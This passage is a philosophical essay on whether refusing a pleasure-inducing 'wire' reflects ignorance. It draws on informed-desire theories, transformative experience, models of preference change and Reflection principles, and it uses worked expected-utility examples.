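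This would change some people's minds. If a man's only objection is that the pleasure would fade, he may learn that it doesn't, and his advisor would then tell him to accept. The wire might be good for a patient in constant pain whose main wish is for the pain to stop, just as water is good for Lonnie. Railton would not rule this out just because other people find such a life unattractive. He thinks that, because of how people are made, some "not-very-appetizing things" may be essential to their flourishing.

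Learning the facts could also turn people against the wire. Someone who wants it might learn that this particular device produces hardly any pleasure. He would then have made the same kind of mistake as Lonnie, who wants milk because he doesn't know it will make him feel worse.

Ana refuses because she wants to finish her research and stay involved in other people's lives, and her advisor may find nothing to correct in that. The advisor can tell her that she would stop missing these things as soon as the current came on. That is true and relevant, but Ana can reply that it is part of what she is trying to avoid. Nothing on the list gives her a reason to stop caring about her work, unless it turns out that her project is hopeless or that she cares about it only as a way of feeling good.

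An advisor who was a wirehead might reach the opposite verdict about herself. Railton's procedure begins with a person's actual make-up, and in a footnote he makes what is good for someone at a given time depend on facts that exist at that time. The current could therefore be good for a woman who has lived on the wire for ten years and cares about nothing else, and bad for Ana. Their advisors would not contradict each other, because they advise different people.

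The accounts also differ on whether knowing the facts is enough to be fully informed. Brandt's procedure uses only established facts, which don't include how a perfect wire feels, because nobody has ever had one. If Ana still refuses after considering everything now known, Brandt would have to call her refusal rational, although he could change his mind after the first trials. Sidgwick's forecast has to be emotional as well as intellectual, and Railton's advisor has unlimited imagination, so both accounts would require knowing how the current feels. Wei Dai thought a person who refuses the wire is missing exactly this knowledge. Critics including Rosati, in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubt that anyone could know what every life open to them would feel like.

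## Knowing what an experience feels like

Someone who has never had a migraine can know how long they last, which drugs relieve them and how many working days people lose to them, and still have little idea how bad one is. Ana's knowledge of the wire is like this. She believes it would feel better than anything she has known, but that could mean slightly better than her best holiday or a thousand times as good.

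### A year of torture

To show Paul Crowley that he might be wrong to refuse the wire, Wei Dai imagined a man who has known little pain and so accepts a year of torture in exchange for a year of thinking and doing things. Suppose the worst pain he has felt is a broken toe. He knows that torture is worse but thinks he can bear it, and within minutes he discovers that he has made a terrible mistake.

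The man with the broken toe already wants not to suffer, and he has agreed to far more suffering than he thinks. We can show that he is wrong without giving him a new want. The parallel therefore works well against anyone who refuses the wire after weighing its pleasure against other things. If Crowley thinks that pleasure counts for something but a life of action counts for more, he has compared the two without knowing how much pleasure the wire would give him. The parallel works less well against someone like the committed vegetarian, who does not need to know how good beef tastes to refuse it for the animals' sake.

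Crowley suggested that even a trade-off could be safe from this mistake if the value he places on happiness has a maximum, which more happiness would approach but never reach. Suppose he values *p* units of pleasure at 100*p*/(*p* + 10). Ten units are then worth 50 to him, a hundred units about 91, and a thousand units about 99. If he values a life of thinking and doing things at 120, no amount of pleasure can outweigh it, so he can refuse without knowing how good the wire is. But if he values that life at 95, more than 190 units of pleasure would outweigh it, and he would need to know whether the wire gives him that much.

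Wei Dai thought Crowley might well have such a maximum but did not know. Crowley was guessing too, since it is hard to know where your interest in pleasure would level off if you have never had very much of it.

The parallel also assumes that extreme pleasure is about as good as extreme pain is bad. Few people would accept a minute of the worst torture in exchange for a minute of the greatest bliss. This may show that pleasure matters less than pain, or only that people find agony easier to imagine than bliss.

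### A memory with or without its pull

The friendly AI in Wei Dai's argument might fill the gap by giving Ana a memory of an hour on the wire without switching on a current. Sotala doubted that this would change her mind. He argued that a memory with no emotional or motivational associations would only store, in a different format, what she already knew about the wire, say, that it is a thousand times better than any other pleasure.

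If the memory does keep its pull, Ana may well come away wanting the wire. But Sotala could then say that the pull had given her a new preference, as a craving would, rather than revealing an old one. This leaves a defender of the informed-preference argument with a dilemma, because the memory seems to change Ana if it keeps its pull and to leave her preference as it was if it doesn't.

The first half of the dilemma is argued too quickly. Most people can remember last year's toothache without wincing, yet they still go to the dentist because of it. They already want to avoid pain, and they know from the memory how much pain to expect. Similarly, a woman who had guessed that the wire would be about as nice as a hot bath could change her mind after remembering the bliss, even if the memory stirred no feeling at all.

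The form in which a person knows something can also affect their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Frank Jackson's story of Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Even if she has studied everything science can teach her about colour, she seems to learn something when she first sees red. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns a new fact or gains an ability, such as being able to picture red things, but either would help her choose the colour of her curtains.

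Sotala is right about some refusals, though. If Ana would turn down the wire however good it felt, a flat memory gives her no reason to reconsider, because she learns from it only how good the wire feels, and her refusal did not depend on that.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that a feeling's pull is separate from the information it gives, but pain seems to inform and motivate at once. Someone with her hand on a hot stove does not first notice how the pain feels and then develop a wish for it to stop. If she felt no urge to pull away, we would doubt that she knew how bad it was. Now suppose the man who accepted a year of torture feels one minute of it and begs to cancel. He wants to cancel because he has learned what he agreed to, so it would be strange to say that the minute merely changed his preferences.

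Pleasure makes this harder, because "wanting" can grow in the brain while liking stays level. A memory of the wire might make Ana reach for the switch much more eagerly than the pleasure warranted. Fear can also be stronger than the experience warrants. A boy bitten once by a dog may avoid puppies for years, though the bite did not teach him that puppies are dangerous. So a pull can be part of what a person learns, but she can't tell from its strength how much of it comes from the feeling and how much from a craving. Anyone who thinks the memory would correct Ana has to show that she would want the wire because of how good it felt.

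### Mill's judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have actually experienced both would choose, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. Sobel credits this test with helping to inspire full-information accounts. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasure, whereas under Mill's test an experienced judge's choice settles which option is better, whatever else is true of the two.

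Mill expected his judges to prefer the pleasures of the mind. He thought few people would agree to become an animal, even if promised all the pleasures an animal can have. He wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

Ana, however, has experienced only life without the wire. A man who practised law for twenty years and then spent ten on the wire is better qualified than she is to be one of Mill's judges. If he prefers the wire, Mill's test seems to count against her.

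Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed poetry and conversation later give them up for drink. He answered that they had lost their capacity for the higher pleasures, which he thought was easily lost without use. He could say the same of the lawyer, who may remember winning a difficult case but no longer be able to enjoy winning one. This may often be true, but unless Mill has a separate way to check whether someone has lost the capacity, he can use the same explanation to disqualify every judge who disagrees with him.

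### One advisor, many lives

Ana has to choose between whole lives, which are much harder to sample than pleasures. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the idea of a fully informed judge unworkable for this reason. He later used the example of the carefully tested ice cream to defend informed wants against Enoch, but he still considered his earlier objections serious.

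His example was a first kiss. Suppose an advisor has to know what each of your possible first kisses would be like. If she has them one after another and remembers them all, only the first is a first kiss. She learns from the others only what it is like to kiss someone when she has done it before.

The same happens if Ana's advisor spends ten years on the wire and then tries a life of research. A small, hard-won result that would delight Ana might seem feeble to someone who remembered a decade of bliss. Ana needs to know how research feels to her, and the advisor would learn only how it feels to a former wirehead.

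Sobel therefore considered an advisor with amnesia. She lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. Because she forgets the earlier lives, she can experience a first kiss in each life as her first. But when the memories return, she has to judge them from whatever outlook she has by then, and suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. Sobel added that the whole process might drive her mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like Ana to speak for her would go mad.

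Murphy quotes Sobel's deeper worry that the limitations this procedure removes shape our capacity to value things as we do. Ana's research matters to her partly because she has one working life and has chosen to spend it on this, but an advisor who has lived ten thousand lives may have forgotten what it is like to care about one of them.

Some comparisons are easy. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, which sets out Sobel's argument step by step, imagined two people who each live for a single day. Alice spends hers reading a good book, and Bob spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both lives to know which is better. The reply was that one easy case does not give us a method for the hard ones. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop running, and a program that obviously stops does not refute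 his proof.

According to the same discussion, Sobel asks too much, because his objections work only if the advisor must never make a mistake, a standard that no way of making moral decisions could meet. The discussion also cites Stephen Campbell and Anton Tupa. Campbell proposes that a judge compare lives two at a time and award points for each win, which should give an accurate, though not perfectly precise, ranking. Tupa doubts that the judge has to take up the viewpoint of each life at all.

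These replies may well show that the advisor can still be a source of advice. But Campbell's judge ranks lives by how they feel, so she would probably tell Ana that the wirehead's life feels best, which Ana already believed. And if an advisor can be wrong, what Ana really wants cannot just be whatever the advisor prefers, because there has to be something for the advisor to be wrong about.

### Whether the advisor is still Ana

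Rosati begins with an ideal that many people share, in which someone could survey all the lives open to her and take in the point of view she would have in each. She doubts that anyone could do this and still be herself. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the problem by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of character. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the tastes she had. But someone who decides whether to spend her life attending to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no character of her own, and so no basis for preferring one.

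This fits Ana's choice closely. The advisor has to care how the experiments turn out to know firsthand what Ana's research is like, but she may have to stop caring to know what years on the wire are like. It is unclear whether the advice is supposed to come from the version of her who cares or the version who has stopped.

Rosati also argues that Ana might have no reason to listen to her advisor. For example, a tactless man's advisor needs empathy that the man lacks to understand how he hurts his friends. The advisor may then want him to be kinder, but he may care no more about that than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order for dessert.

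Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, but not that such an advisor is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require full information, but not to those that require only as much as the person can know. This weaker standard is easier to defend but less useful to someone who thinks Ana is wrong. If she cannot know how the wire feels without becoming a wirehead, she can meet the standard and still refuse.

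In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (LessWrong, December 2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson proposed a way around some of these problems. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Personal CEV does this for one individual. They point out that a method of finding out what is good for someone can be useful even if it sometimes fails, whereas a definition of what is good for them has to be right in every case.

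Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom. A computer simulates many versions of Ana, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and gives some of them seats. The members vote and make trades, so Ana at thirty can bargain with Ana at sixty if they disagree. No member has to live more than one life, so none needs amnesia. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that no member could compare her own life with all the others. They also warn that picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane.

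The wire makes the choice of members even more delicate, because the number of seats given to wireheaded members probably decides the result. These members would presumably vote for the wire with great conviction, but the current would give them that conviction whether or not the wire suited Ana. Since they care about nothing else, they could also trade their votes on every other question for votes on this one.

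### Becoming a vampire

Similar problems arise for real people making ordinary choices. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire, quickly and painlessly. You would be immortal and very strong, and you would gain new senses. You would also have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, though it could come from cows and chickens. All your friends have already become vampires and say they would never go back. When you ask them what it is like, they say you have to be a vampire to know.

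Paul asks how you could make this choice rationally. You can't do it by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you don't know what it is like to be a vampire. Your friends' enthusiasm is suspect, since they now have the preferences of vampires. Ana has the same reason to be wary of enthusiastic wireheads.

An experience can teach you something you could not have known beforehand, which Paul calls epistemic transformation. Her everyday example is durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others find revolting. If you have never tried durian, she thinks you cannot choose between it and pineapple at breakfast by asking which you would like better. Tasting durian will not cause a personal transformation, which is a change in what you care about. That kind of change can happen without feeling anything new. For example, a man who has visited hospitals all his life might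 make one more visit and decide to become a nurse.

Paul calls an experience transformative when it both teaches a person what it is like and changes their core preferences. In *Transformative Experiences*, Arvan lists her main examples as having a first child, gaining a new sense and becoming a vampire, while Mary's first sight of colour is an example of epistemic transformation. In *Expanding transformative experience*, Carel and Kidd (2019) argue that such experiences can also be bad or mixed and can build up slowly. A year of torture would surely qualify, and so would a life of wireheading.

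If Paul is right, Ana cannot justify her refusal by saying that she has pictured both lives and prefers her own. A friend who has never had a wire cannot picture both lives either, so he cannot use that comparison to tell her to accept. Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* explains that, on her view, this discovery can be valuable even if the experience is bad.

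This advice suits parenthood better than wireheading. Parents keep learning about their child and themselves for decades. A wirehead may learn nearly everything they can from the current in the first few minutes, and Ana already has a fair idea that she would become someone who sits in a chair and wants the current on.

### Choosing without knowing

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several of their replies. Harman points out that people who helped raise a much younger sibling know something about being a parent. Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) modelled how people make such guesses. For example, someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make an informed decision about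 trying a yellow one.

Ana may be able to imagine what the wire feels like from pleasures she has already had, as someone might imagine the taste of a yellow grape from other grapes. Pleasure comes in degrees, and she has felt quite a lot of it, so she is better placed than someone born deaf who wonders what hearing is like. But the man with the broken toe could also have tried to imagine worse pain from the pain he knew, and he would probably have greatly underestimated it.

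Others reply that you can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It is surely rational to look. Paul answers that you would then be relying on other people's reports, and that a choice as personal as whether to have a child should rest on values you yourself assign.

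The box raises a more basic problem for Ana. She has already granted that the wire feels wonderful. If looking in the box also meant that she would never again work or care about her sister, knowing that everyone enjoyed it wouldn't answer her main question.

Reports from wireheads can also mislead Ana about the pleasure. Sarah Moss gives an example in which half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who go without an epidural do. A woman who plans to go without one, or has not decided, cannot assume that her own chance is a half. Similarly, if 95% of wireheads were delighted, Ana could not assume that her own chance was 95%, because they had all agreed to the operation. People who refuse it might react differently, and there are no reports from them because they have never had wires.

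Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, find it surprising that Paul concludes such choices cannot be rational in the usual way, and they attribute her conclusion to how she understands transformative experiences. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds some important truth in her view, but only for a narrow set of choices, such as trying a new taste in a safe place where nothing else important is at stake. This includes trying durian but not Ana's choice about the wire, because she has a great deal to lose.

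Richard Pettigrew (2019) tries to handle the change in what a person cares about. On his account, Ana should estimate how likely she is to end up with each possible set of preferences, and then combine the preferences of her present and later selves, giving each a weight. Suppose she now rates a wirehead's life at 20 out of 100 and her own at 70. Nine wireheads in ten come to rate their life at 100 and the tenth rates it at 50, so her expected later rating is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. If her present self gets weight *w* and her later self gets the rest, the wirehead's life scores

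20*w* + 95(1 − *w*) = 95 − 75*w*

Her own life scores 70, assuming she would still rate it at 70 if she refused the wire. The wire therefore scores higher if *w* is less than one third.

So the result depends on how much weight Ana gives her current preferences. The calculation also assumes that a 95 from a wirehead means the same as a 95 from Ana. Paul objected in 2022 that such comparisons may not be possible, and that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like a group of strangers whose preferences must be combined. Even if Pettigrew's method works, it is a way for Ana to choose when her preferences will change, and it doesn't show that she is mistaken about the preferences she has now.

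Ana may also doubt that the later woman would be her in the way that matters. The philosopher Chan makes this point about Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the reward is infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, the unbeliever would not receive that happiness. Molouki and colleagues (2020) found that people see changes in a person's morals and personality as especially drastic, but also that they see unwelcome changes as more drastic. So Ana's feeling that she would be gone may partly reflect how much she dislikes the change.

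### How much to doubt a refusal

Ana can find out how much her ignorance matters by asking whether she would still refuse if the wire felt ten times better than she expects. If her answer is "maybe not", she is weighing pleasure against other things, and she should be about as unsure of her refusal as she is of the pleasure. If she is sure she would still refuse, because she has promised to look after her sister, not knowing how the wire feels should hardly trouble her. She could be wrong even about this, since people often say that nothing would change their minds and then change them when they get a better offer.

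Suppose she is weighing. She values the life she has at 100 and had guessed that the wire would be worth 50 to her. After reading Wei Dai, she thinks there is a one in five chance that if she knew the feeling, and nothing else about her changed, she would value the wire at 200. Its expected value is now

0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 50 = 80

She should still refuse, but with less confidence than before. The wire is the better choice only if that chance is greater than one in three. The story of the man who accepted torture gives her a reason to put the chance above zero, because people who have felt only mild versions of something probably underestimate the extremes. To put it above one in three, she would need evidence about people who know the feeling, still care about what she cares about, and choose the wire anyway.

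Ana may also be underestimating experiences she could have if she refuses the wire. If she is thirty, she may go on to have a child, or spend fifteen years on a problem and solve it. She has never felt either, and on Paul's view she cannot know what having a child is like until she has one.

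## How to tell learning from alteration

Suppose someone finds a way to show Ana how the wire feels, and afterwards she wants it. A defender of the informed-preference argument will say she has learned something, while Sotala would say the demonstration has changed her. The argument works only if the defender is right, because its second premise is that Ana could have the knowledge and otherwise stay the same.

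### Wei Dai's list

Sotala ended *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* by asking what makes one way of altering a mind more acceptable than another. Wei Dai answered with a list of eight ways wants can change, most of which he took from a comment by another contributor, Andreas. He gave a verdict on each and asked whether everyone could agree. The examples in the last column are not Wei Dai's.

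| How the want changes | Wei Dai's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | A hedonist works out that his own theory favours the wire |
| 2. Updating on new evidence | Acceptable | Tom tastes sushi |
| 3. Correcting a past computational error | Acceptable | A football fan, picturing the week after a big win, remembers his deadlines |
| 4. Forgetting information | It depends | Sobel's advisor forgets one life before she lives the next |
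| 5. Making a new computational error | Unacceptable | A patient turns down an operation because "ten in a hundred die" sounds worse than "ninety survive" |
| 6. Unintentional physical modification, such as brain damage | Unacceptable | Mr. B.'s electrodes leave him devoted to Johnny Cash |
| 7. Intentional physical modification | It depends | Arneson's pill replaces his love for Sam with a love of television |
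| 8. Other | It depends | A young mother comes to love a child she had good reason not to have |

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what someone already knows. The hedonist in the first row has all the facts he needs but has never put them together.

Wei Dai placed his own argument in the second category, since how the wire feels would be one more piece of evidence. He thought predicting what people would want after someone had turned them into anti-wireheads was more like the sixth. Strictly, the case of a surgeon who deliberately turns someone into an anti-wirehead belongs in the seventh, where Wei Dai left the verdict open, but his point stands because the anti-wirehead has not learned anything.

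Learning here means the first three categories, and most of the others are alteration. The verdicts on which changes are acceptable are less secure than the categories themselves. Mr. B.'s new taste in music was an accident of brain surgery, which puts it among the unacceptable changes, yet it seems to have done him only good. New evidence can also mislead. In the choice blindness experiments, the experimenter handed a woman a photograph she had not picked as if it were her choice, which gave her excellent evidence that she had picked it. If she then came to prefer that face, her preference changed by a route on the acceptable part of the list. Sotala was also unsure whether it is all right to update people on evidence, or to correct their errors, if they do not want it.

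A bigger problem is that one event can belong to two categories. The vegetarian who was forced to eat beef learned that it was delicious and also acquired a craving. Loeb's fully informed advisor learned about every famine and every murder, which made her too depressed to care what happened to her. A demonstration of the wire would probably teach Ana something and alter her too, so we need a way to separate what she learned from whatever else happened to her.

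### Beliefs and utilities

In the standard theory of rational choice, what you choose depends on how likely you think each possible result is (its probability) and how much you want it (its utility). To find an option's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. A rational person takes the option with the highest expected utility.

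Wei Dai's ice cream example is easy to put in this form. Suppose you give a delicious ice cream a utility of 10 and a dull one a utility of 4, and you add 1 for a red one because you like red. You know nothing about the two flavours, so you think each has a 0.5 probability of being delicious:

red: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 8

blue: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

You choose the red. Then the friendly AI tells you that you would choose the blue if you knew how both tasted. You now think that the blue is delicious with probability 0.9 and the red with probability 0.2:

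red: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 + 1 = 6.2

blue: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

You switch to the blue. Your probabilities have changed, but a delicious ice cream is still worth 10 to you and you still like red.

Suppose instead that the AI tells you nothing, but a surgeon makes you indifferent to red and gives you a passion for blue worth 3. The probabilities are still 0.5, so the red scores 7 and the blue scores 10. You choose the blue again, but this time because the surgeon has changed your utilities. In both cases, a stranger behind you in the queue would see a customer who used to order red and now orders blue.

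Sotala's other customer, who wants the best ice cream that is not blue, might subtract 20 from the score of anything blue. After the AI's news, the blue scores −10.6. Even if he were certain that the blue was delicious and the red was dull, the blue would score −10 and the red 5. No news about taste could make him switch, so if he asks for blue after a demonstration, something else must have changed his choice.

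*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2009) compares three more general models by what each allows to vary. In the first, classical conditioning, only a person's information changes, as when a diner learns that a restaurant is Japanese. The second, Jeffrey conditioning, also lets her prior beliefs change, which affects what she makes of the information. For example, she may change her mind about how good Japanese restaurants usually are. The third, generalized conditioning, lets her fundamental desires change as well. The AI's news about ice cream fits the first model, but only the third can describe the surgeon's work.

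An earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007), treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, not as the mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. This kind of change is hard to place on Wei Dai's list. When Katherine wonders whether she wants another child and decides that she does, she may have no new evidence and have corrected no mistake. Nobody has tampered with her, though, so her decision would have to go under "other".

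A model of preference change may also fail to distinguish learning from alteration. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's approach with Sven Ove Hansson's, and argues that Bradley's is unrealistic and neglects an important way in which preferences change. But both models address how to keep the rest of a person's preferences consistent once some have changed. Suppose the wire makes Ana prefer the current to her sister's company, and she has always preferred her sister's company to the opera. To be consistent, she must now prefer the current to the opera. A wirehead could make every such adjustment and have preferences as consistent as anyone's, but this would not be evidence that she had learned anything.

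The ice cream calculation is also hard to apply to Ana. The customer knew what it was like to eat something delicious and could say how much he wanted it, but Ana has never felt anything like the wire. If she already has a utility for pleasure that strong, she can learn from a demonstration that the wire provides it. If she has none, the demonstration has to supply the utility as well as the belief, and we can't tell from the calculation whether she discovered that utility or the current created it.

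### Changes of attention

Some preferences change without new information or surgery. Dietrich and List (2010) argue in *Where do preferences come from?* that people form preferences by focusing on a few properties of the options, and that their preferences can change when they focus on different ones.

In Dietrich and List's main example, someone choosing a cake cares about both sweetness and health, but more about health. When she has both properties in mind, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet, unhealthy one, but she prefers the sweet one when she is thinking only of sweetness. Her knowledge of the cakes and her ranking of the properties stay the same. They also mention a man who used to care whether food was rich but, since having gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. In *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011), they apply a similar model to changes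 caused by experience or by psychological factors other than information.

Ana's preferences could change in this way too if a description of the wire makes her think only about the joy or only about the chair.

A change of attention can be a kind of learning. If Ana had overlooked that she would stop visiting her sister, a friend who reminded her would be correcting a mistake. But a change of attention can also mislead people. Dietrich and List describe an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he knows that, once inside, he will focus on the tempting properties of wine and want to drink. He already knows about those properties before he goes in, so going in would change what he wants without teaching him anything about them.

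Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to say which properties people will notice. They distinguish the properties a person focuses on from those she ought to focus on by some standard. The distinction is useful, but the standard has to come from ethics. Their model also assumes that a person's ranking of the properties stays the same, so it cannot describe a case where a surgeon makes Ana care less about her sister, no matter how hard Ana thinks about her.

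### One change, two descriptions

The examples so far have stipulated whether beliefs or utilities changed. With real people, we observe only what they do and say, and a determined theorist can often explain both without assuming any change in what they want.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), tried to explain human behaviour in general without appealing to changes in taste. They proposed that there is nothing to dispute because tastes hardly differ between people and do not change capriciously, whereas economists had usually taken the phrase to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their view, if behaviour changes, an economist should look for a change in prices or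 incomes, including hidden ones.

Stigler and Becker argued that someone who hears a lot of good music and comes to want more of it has not changed her tastes, though it seems obvious that she has. In their account, she has always wanted musical appreciation rather than music itself, and she produces it from her time and her skill as a listener. Listening builds that skill, so an hour at a concert now yields more appreciation than it used to. Because the same amount of appreciation takes her less time, she produces more of it.

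Stigler and Becker explained heroin addiction in a similar way. The user wants euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose a dose gives him 10 units of euphoria at first but only 2 after a year. If he is willing to settle for 8 units but not much less, he now takes four doses instead of one and gets less euphoria, though he wants it exactly as much as before. Stigler and Becker concluded that people become addicted to heroin because they cut back so little on euphoria as it gets harder to produce, rather than cutting back so little because they are addicted. They added that a user who accurately foresaw all this and took heroin anyway would be worse off if someone stopped him.

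One could describe a wirehead in the same terms. She always wanted pleasure, and the operation has made it almost free. On this description, Ana has the same tastes and would behave the same way at the same price. But Ana can have the operation for free and still refuses, so the theorist has to find a hidden cost that Ana would bear and the wirehead does not. Perhaps the wirehead has lost her skill at enjoying research, so she loses nothing by giving it up. This explanation is as hard to refute as Mill's similar claim about people who abandon poetry for drink.

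Such a story is always available, but that doesn't make it a good one. As Bradley objected, the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed may be as arbitrary as the changes in taste they replace. With drugs and electrodes, there is also a known physical cause. If wants depend on the brain, it would be surprising if running a current through the relevant parts never changed any of them. Stigler and Becker also held that tastes are much the same in everyone. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) tested people's attitudes to risk and competition and their confidence in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an experiment named after Stigler and Becker's paper, and found considerable differences. Stigler and Becker could still attribute these to people's different histories.

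Dietrich and List give more specific reasons why new information cannot explain every change in preference, and these amount to a rough test for learning. First, someone who learns has to update by Bayes' theorem, so what she finds out must be something she had already considered and given some probability. Second, a person who expects only to learn has no reason to restrict her future choices. An alcoholic avoids the bar because he does not expect to learn anything from drinking. Third, learning narrows down the possibilities and normally does not widen them again, so a preference based on information should not keep switching back and forth as her surroundings change.

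Two of the patients with electrodes fail this test. The woman who begged her family to keep the stimulator away from her was trying to stop herself from using it, and she evidently did not expect to learn anything from another hour at the dial. Mr. B. went back to listening to the Rolling Stones whenever his stimulator's battery ran down, although he had forgotten nothing he knew about Johnny Cash.

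Failing the test shows that something other than learning occurred, but it does not show that a basic want has changed. Mr. B. may always have wanted to hear whatever sounded best to him, and the current may have changed what sounded best. His beliefs about the songs could then have been right both before and after the change. The same goes for a man who eats sushi until his palate adapts. So a person's choice can change because of a change in what they believe, what they want or what pleases them. A wire seems likely to change what pleases people, and it may well change their beliefs and wants too.

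### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

The comparison between old and new utilities assumes that people had definite utilities to start with. Economists and psychologists have argued about this for decades. The economist Charles Plott holds that people have consistent preferences but have to discover them. They may choose impulsively in an unfamiliar situation, but with practice, feedback and something at stake, they come to choose what they really prefer. The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks that people often construct a preference only when asked for one, and that how the question is put affects what they construct.

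Both men worked on the best-known experiment in this dispute. In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that people contradict themselves about certain pairs of bets. One bet offers a very good chance of a small prize, and the other a smaller chance of a large one. Many people choose the safer bet but, when asked what they would sell each bet for, name a higher price for the riskier one, so they seem to prefer each bet to the other.

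Plott and David Grether suspected that this contradiction would disappear under proper economic conditions, and in 1979 they published experiments designed to discredit it. The contradiction persisted even with real money. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the riskier bet gave 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Each was worth about $3.85 on average.

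This seemed to favour Slovic. If people have a settled preference between two bets, it should not depend on whether they are choosing or naming a price. But in 1996 James Cox and Grether reported that when people bid for such bets in repeated auctions, their bids came to agree with their choices. Plott can say that practice helped them discover what they wanted, and Slovic can say that the auction gave them a consistent preference they had not had before. The results do not show which of them is right, for much the same reason that the stranger in the queue could not tell the AI's customer from the surgeon's.

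If Slovic is right about the wire, then before someone demonstrates it to Ana, there may be no fact about how much she wants pleasure of that strength. She would form a preference during the demonstration, rather than having an existing one revealed or overwritten, and a different demonstration might have led her to form a different one. Wei Dai's friendly AI would then have nothing definite to report. But we should not generalise too far from bets that people had never thought about before the experiment. Ana has wanted to look after her sister for years, and would presumably say so however someone asked her.

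### Trusting your future beliefs

It would help to know when people should defer to what they will think later. Philosophers have worked this out most carefully for beliefs. In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. Roughly, how strongly you believe something now should match how strongly you expect to believe it later. If *P*₁ is your probability now, *P*₂ your probability later and *E*₁ what you now expect on average, then

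*P*₁(*A*) = *E*₁(*P*₂(*A*))

Suppose Ana is waiting for the result of an experiment. She thinks there is a 50% chance that it will leave her 80% confident in her theory and a 50% chance that it will leave her 20% confident. She should now be 50% confident, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If she were already sure that the result would persuade her, she would have no reason to wait for it before accepting the theory.

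The principle fails when something other than evidence will cause the later belief. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that convinces people that they can fly. If you know that someone has slipped you a dose, you can confidently predict that in an hour you will believe you can fly, but that prediction gives you no reason to believe it now. William Talbott pointed out that the principle also fails for ordinary forgetting. You are certain tonight that you had spaghetti for dinner, and you know that in a year you will not remember what you ate, but this is no reason to be less certain tonight.

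Christensen's drug is a physical modification, and Talbott's forgotten dinner is the fourth item on Wei Dai's list. The principle holds only for the kinds of change that Wei Dai called acceptable.

Van Fraassen (1995) replied that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disorder his mind and had his crew tie him to the mast. He also stopped relying on his original argument for the principle, which was that a bookmaker could offer a series of bets to anyone who violates Reflection and be sure of taking their money. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that this works only if people are infallible in ways that they are not. Without that assumption, people face a certain loss if they update on evidence in a nonstandard way, but not if they only violate Reflection. If this is correct, a rational person must change her beliefs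 in the right way, but she need not agree in advance with whatever she will end up believing.

### Trusting your future desires

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, gives a parallel principle for desires. The full title of his paper refers to Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing, and his idea is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Desire Reflection requires that how desirable something seems to you now should equal how desirable you expect it to seem later:

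*Des*₁(*X*) = *E*₁(*Des*₂(*X*))

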